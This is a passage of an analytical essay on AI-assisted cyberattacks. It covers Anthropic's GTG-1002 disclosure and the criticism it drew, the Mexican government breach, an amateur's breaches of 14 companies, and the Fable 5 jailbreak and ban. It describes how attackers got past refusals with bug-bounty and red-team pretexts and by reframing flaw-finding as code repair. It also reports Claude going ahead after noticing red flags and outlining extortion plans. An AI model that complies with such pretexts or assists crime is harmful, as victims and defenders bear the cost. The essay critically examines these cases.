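The two complaints can't both be fully right. Anyone who cites GTG-1002 as proof that the safeguards failed badly is relying on Anthropic's description of a serious attack, which the second group of critics considers unreliable. Tentler's disbelief also depends on refusals being a real obstacle. A Hacker News commenter called neuroelectron reasoned the same way, writing that Claude rejected nine out of ten of his prompts and that it made no sense for a spy to have got through. Others replied that Claude had rarely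 or never refused them anything. If refusals are as strict as neuroelectron says, Anthropic's safeguards have a substantial effect. But if ACCount37 is right that anyone can get round them in an hour, Tentler loses his main reason for doubting the attack.

Weaker versions of the two complaints are compatible and fit the evidence best. The attackers tricked Claude into doing fairly routine work with common tools, most of the targets held out, and Anthropic overstated the result. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, also saw nothing new to defend against in the techniques, but he thought defenders would have much less time to notice an attack. Beaumont's estimate of zero impact leaves out that lost time and the extra targets that one operator can now handle.

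### Why the missing indicators mattered

The most common complaint was that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as an internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that let defenders recognise an attack on their own networks. An offensive-security specialist who writes as djnn argued in a blog post that the report "smells like bullshit" and set out the professional standard for such reports. According to djnn, whom The Stack quoted at length, a threat report is mainly meant to help other people find out whether the same attackers have got into their systems, so it should list the domains, addresses, file fingerprints and tools involved, and recommend what to do. Anthropic's report named no tools, and another security consultant described it as "90% Flex 10% Value".

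Other companies had recently published more technical detail. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity released technical indicators for a group with suspected links to China that seemed to be using language models. OpenAI's misuse report that month matched attackers' behavior to entries in a standard catalogue of techniques.

Indicators also let outsiders check Anthropic's account. A Hacker News commenter explained that companies usually attribute an attack to a known group by comparing it with traces that others have published, and that they are expected, as a courtesy, to publish their own in return. Anthropic had named a government as the attack's sponsor without publishing such traces. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. He said that the attackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, that the targets suited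 China's Ministry of State Security, and that the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter noted in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking.

Many practitioners doubted the attribution because they saw no need for Chinese spies to use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought spies who wanted to stay hidden would have built something private, so perhaps these attackers wanted Washington to notice. A Hacker News commenter thought the attackers risked little by using Claude, because if Anthropic noticed, it could at worst block their account, and they would open another.

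Anthropic's defenders replied that it is not a security vendor. EMM_386 compared the report to Microsoft announcing that people were spreading malware through Excel, described it as a warning for policymakers and other AI companies, and asked what the indicators would even be. Klein told CyberScoop that indicators did exist and that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. Private sharing helps those organisations, but not companies left out of it or sceptics who want to check whether the attack happened.

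It is less clear how much defenders lost. Beaumont complained that the report gave them nothing to act on, but he also thought their existing tools would catch the attack. If he was right about the tools, file fingerprints would have added little, though the addresses of the attackers' servers could still have helped. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but asked for more useful details: which tasks AI had really sped up, where the model had invented things, and how often people had to step in. Prompts and code samples would have shown this and, unlike a list of addresses, would have tested the claim that made the campaign newsworthy.

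MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, later added the campaign to MITRE ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry lists about two dozen techniques, so Anthropic's account was detailed enough for MITRE to supply part of what djnn had found missing. Every technique in the entry rests on Anthropic's own report, so the entry doesn't independently confirm that report. MITRE is also more cautious than Anthropic about the culprit, describing a "likely China nexus" actor without mentioning state sponsorship.

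### Would an advertisement have looked different?

Several critics called the report marketing. Hacker News commenters compared it to firearm advertisements that show frightening criminals with frightening guns. Nielsen likened it to a protection racket, because Anthropic warned that AI had made attacks easier and then advised security teams to adopt AI for defence. Anthropic had itself asked why it should keep developing models that people can misuse in this way, and answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, and accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

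LeCun's version is the least convincing. He worked for Meta, a leading publisher of open-weight models, so he had an interest too. Anthropic's report recommends threat sharing, better detection and stronger safeguards, but it doesn't propose restricting open models. It also describes spies misusing a closed model, which would be poor evidence that closed models are safer.

Much of Anthropic's report would look the same whether the campaign happened roughly as described or Anthropic made it up. A company describing a real attack would still dwell on how capable its product was and recommend buying more AI. It might also withhold names and addresses to protect victims or an investigation, while a company that had invented an attack would have none to give. These features show that Anthropic had a commercial interest, which nobody disputes, but they can't show whether the attack was real.

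Other details would be odd if Anthropic had invented the campaign. Anthropic said it had notified victims and the authorities and shared indicators with outside firms, so many people could have contradicted it. A month later one of its managers, Logan Graham, testified about the campaign to Congress, where knowingly making a false statement is a crime. An invented attack would also have been better advertising for a safety-minded company if the safeguards had stopped it in time. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that its product made up results, though this point is weaker than the others because a liar might include embarrassing details to seem honest.

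It is much harder to rule out that Anthropic exaggerated the campaign than that it invented it. The error about speed made Claude look more impressive, and Anthropic had overstated Claude's hacking skills before. In 2024 its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, claimed that one of its models could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan then showed that in Clinton's example the model appeared to have hallucinated both the bug and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. That history is a reason to distrust Anthropic's qualitative claims. An independent analyst with access to the logs could check the numbers, including the 80% to 90% figure.

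People have since made the same charge about most of Anthropic's warnings, and about OpenAI's when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to Mythos, a model that Anthropic described as too risky to release. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had argued that withholding Mythos was costing the company a lot of revenue. The essay replies that he never considered that the model might not be ready and that Anthropic might be building excitement before its IPO.

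That is a fair criticism of Wiblin, but it is weak as a general argument, because even a true warning from a company about its own product might raise its share price. The charge becomes useful when it leads to a prediction. If Anthropic were warning about Mythos only to create excitement, outsiders who later used the model should find it much weaker than advertised, whereas if the warnings were sincere, they should find it roughly as the company described. In November 2025 a sceptic could have similarly predicted that nobody would find other attackers working the way GTG-1002 had.

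### What disclosure costs

Anthropic voluntarily published its account of GTG-1002 and faced mockery and calls for prosecution as a result. It also drew a letter from three Republican committee leaders, who asked the company for a witness 13 days after publication, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). At the hearing, Graham told members that the attackers had neither hacked the company nor gained access to the model's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

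A laboratory that had suffered the same misuse and kept quiet would have had none of this trouble. Some practitioners saw the problem. A Hacker News commenter called skybrian pointed out that a company that doesn't disclose will face criticism for a cover-up. But that happens only if the secret gets out. Suppose disclosure costs a laboratory an amount D, after subtracting any credit it earns, and that an undisclosed case becomes public with probability p and then costs it C. Silence is cheaper whenever

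p × C < D.

If one hidden case in 20 comes out, disclosure is in a laboratory's interest only if getting caught would do more than 20 times as much damage. A laboratory that never looks for misuse does even better than one that hides it. It saves the investigators' wages, and when a victim or a journalist finds a case, it can truthfully say that it didn't know, which reduces the damage.

D isn't always positive, however. Easterly gave Anthropic credit, and Lee wrote that it "did everything right". Graham's appearance before Congress was an ordeal, but also a chance to influence policy, and the committee had also invited Google, which had disclosed nothing about GTG-1002. Anthropic has kept publishing such reports, so it presumably thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Someone who believes that disclosure is advertising would agree. But the trade-off is most favorable for a company that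 markets itself on safety. A competitor with a different reputation would get the ridicule without as much of the credit, so it has less reason to look for such incidents.

The law can change some of these costs. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from liability when they share data about threats. This makes it safer for companies to share what they find, but doesn't give them a reason to search. The act was due to expire the month after the hearing. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, asks for a ten-year extension.

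Practitioners' reactions also affect laboratories' incentives to publish. A laboratory can respond to criticism that a report lacks indicators of compromise by including them next time, but it can only satisfy critics who treat any report as an admission of guilt if it stops publishing. Both kinds of criticism were common in November 2025, often in the same thread.

### Which cases the public hears about

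Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It warns that its cases are the most notable and novel found so far and "aren't typical misuse." Anthropic says it publishes the cases because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services.

Many cases never get a write-up. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week, and that figure includes only the accounts it caught. Its investigators pick a few operations from these to describe, and journalists then pick one or two of those. Unusual cases are the most likely to be chosen at each step.

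This selection misleads readers who judge AI-assisted crime by the published cases. They will think it is rare and mostly the work of spies and master criminals. Practitioners who read only the headlines see one alarming first after another, so the safeguards seem to be always failing and the company always boasting.

The selection also weakens some of Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic states in its September report that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals. The cases show that attackers of all these kinds can now work this way, so the sceptic's 2025 prediction would have failed, at least on Anthropic's evidence. AI did most of the work in a majority of the cases, but investigators chose them partly for their novelty, so they don't show how common this is among attackers in general.

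Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and mentioned their safeguards when it reported this. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their activity better.

One of the criminal cases shows a weakness in account bans. Members of an extortion ring stole AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers, then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account behind a stolen key belongs to a real customer with a normal history, so it may not look suspicious. Banning it punishes the customer, while the thieves switch to another key.

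The September report comes much closer to the standard djnn described. It names malware, criminals' aliases and a web domain, and has a section of indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had published its own report in July on how that group infected hotel guests' devices, which provides some outside evidence. Anthropic may have responded to the criticism, or its investigators may have become more experienced. An X user quoted in an article about biological weapons in The National (2026) still dismissed the report as "more stuff that cannot be verified" that the media repeat without asking questions. The user had a point about biological weapons, because outsiders cannot check what someone asked Claude about a pathogen in the way a defender can search a network for a malicious file that Anthropic has named.

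## The breach of Mexican government systems and how the story spread

Almost everything the public knows about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, but the next widely reported case came from an outside company, the Israeli startup Gambit Security. In late February 2026 it reported that someone had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems and copy a large amount of data. Within days people were retelling the story on X and on blogs, and they disagreed about whether Claude had taken two prompts to persuade or a thousand.

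### What Gambit found

Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to watch hackers online when they found publicly visible evidence of recent attacks, including long conversations between a hacker and Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story, the hacking began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. Gambit said the hacker had breached the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The hacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including voter records, government employees' login details, civil registry files and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

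Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million tax records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. Even if these records had filled all 150 gigabytes, each would have had less than 800 bytes, enough for a few lines of text. Unless the data were compressed, the hacker took something more like a very long table than a collection of full tax returns. That is still enough for identity fraud, and Gambit thought the hacker was after government identities.

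The hacker told Claude the work was for a bug bounty and asked it to test the tax authority's defences. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs and command history. It called these "red flags" and pointed out that an honest bug hunter needs to document what he does, not hide it. The hacker stopped arguing and tried a different approach, which got past the safeguards.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes a longer technical report that Gambit published in April. According to the report, the jailbreak took 40 minutes. The campaign used more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, and Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. Claude still refused some requests throughout the campaign, asking for proof of authorisation or declining to build particular tools.

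Gambit said the hacker also used OpenAI's models, asking ChatGPT for advice when Claude got stuck and using GPT-4.1 to turn data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports, which went back to Claude. OpenAI said its tools had refused the prohibited requests the company identified. Both statements could be true, because a request to summarise a file doesn't look like an attack, and OpenAI may not have counted such requests as prohibited.

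Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and confirmed that the hacker had eventually jailbroken Claude. It also said it trains Claude on examples of malicious activity, and that Claude Opus 4.6, one of its newest models, has probes that can disrupt misuse.

Gambit sells security and published its findings as it announced that it had raised $61 million, so it had an interest in alarming people. But Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite interest, and both confirmed that the hacker had used their services, so the misuse is well established. The size of the theft is less certain. The figures all come from Gambit, the electoral institute said it had found no breach, and Jalisco, one of the four states, denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Agencies that lose data have reasons to deny it, but their networks hold the best evidence of what was taken.

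### How the story changed

Bloomberg's story was behind a paywall, so many people read a shorter version elsewhere. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reported that Claude "originally refused the nefarious demands until eventually relenting". That is accurate, but it omits why Claude objected and that the hacker had to change his approach, which makes it seem that Claude gave in to nagging. Anthropic's spokesperson had encouraged this reading by telling Bloomberg that the hacker probed Claude continuously until something worked.

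On X, an account called NIK retold the story as a joke dialogue. The hacker mentions a bug bounty, Claude refuses because "that violates AI safety guidelines", the hacker "just kept asking", and Claude agrees to help hack the entire Mexican government. Neither of Claude's lines appears in Bloomberg's story. Engadget embedded a nearly identical post from another account, and PJ Media, a conservative American site, reproduced NIK's.

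PJ Media also altered a quotation from Gambit's chief strategy officer, who had told Bloomberg that "it" produced thousands of detailed reports on what the hacker should attack next. PJ Media replaced "it" with Claude's name in brackets. But Bloomberg had placed the sentence after a paragraph about ChatGPT, and the 2,597 reports in Gambit's later account came from OpenAI's model. *Anthropic's Safety Paradox*, a blog post by zecheng, said Claude generated "thousands of detailed exploitation scripts", while Gambit counted a little over 400 custom attack scripts.

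The number of prompts changed even more. In *Hackers Jailbroke Claude to Steal 195M Mexican Taxpayer Records*, a short post that also promotes his own product, Abyzov wrote that the hackers used more than 1,000 "jailbreak prompts". Gambit's figure covers every prompt in the campaign, and if the jailbreak took only 40 minutes, the hacker presumably sent most of them after it. *Someone Used Claude to Hack an Entire Government* (Clord, 2026) describes far fewer prompts. Claude says no, the hacker asks again, Claude says yes, and "two prompts later" the data is gone.

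| Account | What it took to get past Claude's safeguards | Models named in the attack | Mexican denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims Journal | Refusals, then a change of approach | Claude, ChatGPT | Reported |
| Live Science | 40 minutes, with some refusals afterwards | Claude, GPT-4.1 | Absent |
| NIK's post on X | Asking repeatedly | Claude | Absent |
| PJ Media | Finding the right phrasing | Claude | Absent |
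| Abyzov | More than 1,000 jailbreak prompts | Claude | Absent |
| Clord | Two prompts | Claude | Absent |

Claude's safeguards would have been fairly strong if the hacker really had needed a thousand attempts, and almost nonexistent if he had needed two. Abyzov and Clord nevertheless both concluded that a model's own refusals are not enough. That is a reasonable belief, and they probably held it already, but neither argument depended on the number of prompts.

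Clord's post, the most detailed of these, shows how a wrong fact can produce a wrong explanation. Clord argues that training for helpfulness overwhelms the thinner layer of training for refusals, which resembles Millière's diagnosis of shallow alignment. Clord then imagines Claude's reasoning, in which the bug bounty story satisfies every principle and raises no suspicion. But in the transcript that Gambit gave Bloomberg, Claude noticed that the story did not fit the instructions. Going ahead after noticing this is harder to excuse as an honest mistake, though whether it counts as misalignment depends on the earlier argument about jailbreaks and whose intentions matter.

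Clord also advises developers to verify users' roles, limit the tools they give a model and have a person approve destructive actions. This is good advice for developers whose products strangers will use, but it would not have protected the Mexican agencies, because the hacker was operating Claude himself and could have given it any tools he liked.

Accounts of the breach can differ without being distorted. Live Science reports nine affected agencies and a duration of two and a half months, while Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten agencies and a financial institution. Gambit kept investigating after its first announcement, so some of these numbers may have changed as it learned more.

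Security professionals got a more careful version from Schneier (2026), whose blog post *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* simply quoted three paragraphs of Bloomberg's story. He included Claude's early warning and Anthropic's reply but left out ChatGPT, the denials and Gambit's fundraising. One reader then suggested that a foreign language could act as a code that hides a request from the safeguards. The hacker did write in Spanish, but Bloomberg's reporting doesn't suggest that this was why the jailbreak worked.

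The machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), covered the denials better than the other later retellings. It mentions that authorities denied the breach, then concludes that "the report and expert analysis" show it happened. The report was Gambit's, so anyone who consults the database as a second source is largely getting Gambit's account again.

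### Amplification and signals

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory of how such chains work, called the social amplification of risk. They wanted to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great public concern, while others that experts consider serious cause little. In their theory, news of an event passes through "stations", such as scientists, reporters, government agencies and groups of friends. Each station passes on some of what it receives, drops the rest and adds an interpretation. People respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses can have further effects, such as lost sales, new regulation or distrust of an institution. These effects may do more harm than the original event.

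This describes the Mexican case well. As people retold the story, they gave Claude a larger share of the work and made the jailbreak sound easier. They said less about OpenAI's model, Claude's continuing refusals and the 20 or more security holes in Mexican systems that the hacker had exploited. Kasperson and colleagues allowed for this kind of weakening too. A story about a break-in to badly defended government networks eventually became one about a chatbot that was easy to persuade.

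However, a theory that allows for both strengthening and weakening is hard to refute. When the theory first appeared, the anthropologist Steve Rayner also objected that the term "amplification" implies an undistorted original signal. The first version of this story was Gambit's report, which may itself have been distorted because the company had something to sell.

A stricter test is whether the errors make the event look worse or milder. If people were just careless, about half of their mistakes should make it look milder, but most of the mistakes in these posts make it look worse. One exception is Abyzov's figure of a thousand jailbreak prompts, which implies stronger safeguards than Claude had. Another is Live Science's figure of 295 civil records, which is probably missing the word "thousand" or "million". This gives the theory some support, but it comes from a handful of posts, and striking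 posts are the easiest to find.

The further effects have less support. Anthropic had already released a model with misuse probes when the story broke, so the publicity did not cause that improvement. Anthropic's biggest political problem that month, a dispute with the Pentagon, had also started before the story.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who worked with Kasperson on the theory, argued in 1987 that an event's social impact depends heavily on what it seems to signal about the future. A train crash can kill many people and cause little lasting alarm, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but people took it as a sign that the industry did not have its reactors under control, and it changed the industry for decades.

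People retelling the Mexican breach cared less about the victims than about what it revealed about AI, as Slovic's idea predicts. PJ Media introduced it as "a glimpse into the future", and zecheng called it "a technical proof of failure". None of the bloggers discussed what a thief could do to the people in the tax records. Slovic's idea also predicts a smaller reaction from people who find the event familiar. Schneier's readers, who see government breaches all the time, left four comments, though one quiet thread is weak evidence.

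Slovic thought that reacting to a signal could be reasonable, since a small accident can reveal a large danger. Like GTG-1002, the Mexican breach was a much better signal of how people could misuse Claude than of Claude's own aims. It showed that a determined person could get weeks of hacking out of a commercial model, and later events could show whether this problem was growing.

### Too strict and too lax

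The breach became public in the same week that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. According to zecheng, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to comply. He also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from businesses with military contracts. Anthropic was refusing to allow mass surveillance of American citizens or fully autonomous weapons targeting without human oversight.

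Several people linked the breach to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over Claude's guardrails. PJ Media wondered how an anonymous hacker had got round protections that the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to remove. zecheng wrote that the same guardrails were too restrictive for the Pentagon and too permissive for one determined hacker, and called this a "fundamental indictment" of the current approach to AI safety.

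The Pentagon was complaining about Anthropic's rules. It was a known customer that asked openly for something, and the company's managers refused. The dispute would have been the same even if Claude had followed the rules perfectly. The complaint about Mexico was that Anthropic had failed to enforce its rules, which already prohibited what the hacker was doing. He did it anyway by lying. The two complaints are compatible, because a company can have strict rules and enforce them poorly.

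The contract limits and Claude's trained refusals are separate safeguards, and changing one would barely affect the other. Dropping the two military limits would not have helped the hacker, who wanted neither weapons nor surveillance, and making Claude impossible to jailbreak would not have made it more acceptable to Hegseth. The two complaints seem to conflict mainly because people call both safeguards "guardrails". A single safeguard can be both too strict and too lax if it blocks honest penetration testers but still lets criminals through.

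zecheng was on firmer ground about the incentives. He noted that OpenAI and xAI were reportedly more open to military work, so a company that limits what a powerful customer may do can lose the contract to one that doesn't. Anthropic also gets bad publicity whenever a criminal gets past its safeguards. Together these pressures reward a laboratory for stopping anonymous criminals and penalise it for restraining governments. That could worsen the overinvestment in refusals that Shlegeris described.

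### An amateur and 14 companies

In June 2026 a second set of logs made it easier to judge the risk from unskilled attackers. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, describes how an intruder took over a server belonging to a friend of the group and used it to attack others. Before cleaning up the machine, the friend copied the intruder's working files, which contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, including the prompts, the commands and the models' reasoning.

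Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker knew very little and wrote vague prompts full of typos. OALABS found that he often let Claude "fill in the gaps", from finding weaknesses to writing code to exploit them. He still got data from at least 14 companies, though he failed in an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) adds that the researchers could identify him as a young man in Ethiopia because he had asked the same Claude agent to edit his CV.

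*AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attacker who, like the hacker in the Mexican case, claimed to have permission, in his case for a red-team exercise. It reports that Claude objected nine times and Codex once in more than 1,000 sessions, which is at most about one session in 100. The rate may have been higher for harmful sessions, since some of the work, such as a CV, was innocent. Even so, the session logs are better evidence of weak refusals than most retellings of the Mexican story, because they record many requests by someone with no special skill. But they cover only one attacker, and he used Claude Opus, not Anthropic's most powerful models.

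Kashif also reports that Claude estimated how much money the attacker could make from his victims and outlined ways to do it, including selling their data and extorting them. A real red team might tell a client what a thief could earn from a breach, but it has little use for a plan to collect the money. As with the deleted logs in Mexico, the task did not fit the cover story. This part of the case bears most on alignment, because a model that cared about avoiding harm should have become suspicious then. Claude's logs include its reasoning, so they would show whether it did.

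Both cases came to light because an attacker was careless with his records. Investigators who rely on such mistakes will find more amateurs than professionals, and may conclude that AI mostly helps amateurs. Anthropic's published cases have a different bias, since the company picks the most notable ones. Yet Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in September, that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from how investigators find their cases.

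### The rise of late 2026

None of these cases could show whether AI-assisted attacks were becoming more common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations and handles serious incidents, was better placed to judge, and for most of the year it saw no surge. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates by September, but attacks had not risen comparably.

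At the start of November the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks might be coming. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne expected the rise to come from AI finding and exploiting old, tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, rather than from new methods of attack.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the AI agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical criminal could not already get. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

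Three weeks earlier, officials had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using old flaws, as the NCSC found. Some of the increase may come from victims having learned to look for AI. But the agency relied partly on incident reports from organisations in several sectors, so its finding is much stronger evidence of a trend than repeated accounts of one breach.

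In September, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) described a criminal whose AI agents ran almost unattended. Between 10 and 15 September they started 105 attacks and broke into at least 27 companies, or about one in four. The attacks partly support both sides of the argument over GTG-1002. The techniques were still ordinary, as the sceptics had said a year earlier, but ordinary attacks do more damage when they cost almost nothing. Sela works for Gambit, which has the same commercial interest in these findings as it had in February's. Outsiders can check some of this evidence more easily, though, because the criminal's card-stealing code was still running on victims' websites.

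The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software designed for red-teaming, combined with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Better refusals in Claude would not stop attackers from using open-weight models. The resold access is partly Anthropic's problem, but it is more a matter of account security than of Claude's behavior. Anthropic's September report describes a lone activist who attacked European political groups for a month using only stolen access keys and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners.

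It also describes a gang that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A criminal who bought this access could have sincerely but wrongly reported that Claude had helped him.

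## The ban on Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

The hackers who robbed the Mexican agencies and the 14 companies used models that Anthropic sold to anyone, but since April 2026 the company had reserved Mythos, its strongest model for hacking, for vetted organisations in its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair flaws in their own software before criminals found them. On 9 June it released a new version, Mythos 5, to Glasswing partners, and released Claude Fable 5, the same model with much stricter safeguards, to everyone. Both were offline three days later, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards and the US government had learned of it. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) call this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

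### From release to return

Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Flagged requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. In its launch post, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Tall tales and code*, Anthropic warned that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests".

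Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about their finding first. According to Herrera and Nolan, the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, not just Fable's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have been acting on its own initiative.

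An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The models were still up when, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. that barred foreign nationals from using either one. US rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as customers abroad. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, published the log of a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute and stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

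On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Some sites wrongly reported an earlier return. On 18 June an Anthropic executive had told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident of a return "in the coming days".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose letter had imposed the controls, attached conditions to lifting them. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the ban. He also wrote on X that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*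 (2026). But the dispute was entirely about misuse, meaning what a user could get Fable to do, and nobody had accused the model of pursuing aims of its own.

### Was there a flaw to fix?

Most of what the public learned about Amazon's report came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report, and she thought she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her.

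Moussouris explained in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked three Claude models to review it for security issues. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work. Moussouris wrote that defenders do exactly this every day, and that no developer could remove the ability without making a model worse at repairing software. Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, shared her account with his many readers and called the situation "such a mess".

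Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case, which she did not mention, the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same thing she described, since one way to test a fix is to try the attack again. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the demonstration was probably what alarmed the White House, and that such demonstrations help defenders as well as attackers.

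Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tried could also produce the demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them, and Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence.

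The day after the order, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side. He wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic's first answer was that this was "not a real issue". A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the matter. The two sides may be describing the same conversation, since officials who saw a problem could have heard a refusal when Anthropic said there was nothing to fix.

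They may also have meant different things by a "fix". Sacks wrote that the government would lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, which suggests he meant blocking a single technique. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials wanted guardrails that nobody could get past, which many security experts think is impossible.

Some commenters on LessWrong were unconvinced by Anthropic's defence. They argued that the safeguards were supposed to block the answer and did not, so it hardly mattered that GPT-5.5 would have given it too. Unless the safeguards could tell that a flaw was minor or already known, an attacker could have used the same technique to find flaws that only Mythos can find. This argument is also the best case for the government's decision to single out Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security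 threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the same bypass is more serious in a model that can do more harm without its safeguards.

In a later post on Fable's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it tries to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss, but not all searching for flaws. This is roughly the line that the commenters thought implausible. If the classifiers work as Anthropic intends, Amazon's technique would have failed on harder targets. But Amazon tested it only on known and planted flaws, which could not show whether the classifiers work that way. Anthropic's finding that the technique "did not expose" any ability unique to Mythos is limited for the same reason. To settle the question, someone would have to try the technique on code whose flaws only Mythos can find. The commenters were right that a safeguard had failed,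 but nobody has shown publicly that the failure was dangerous.

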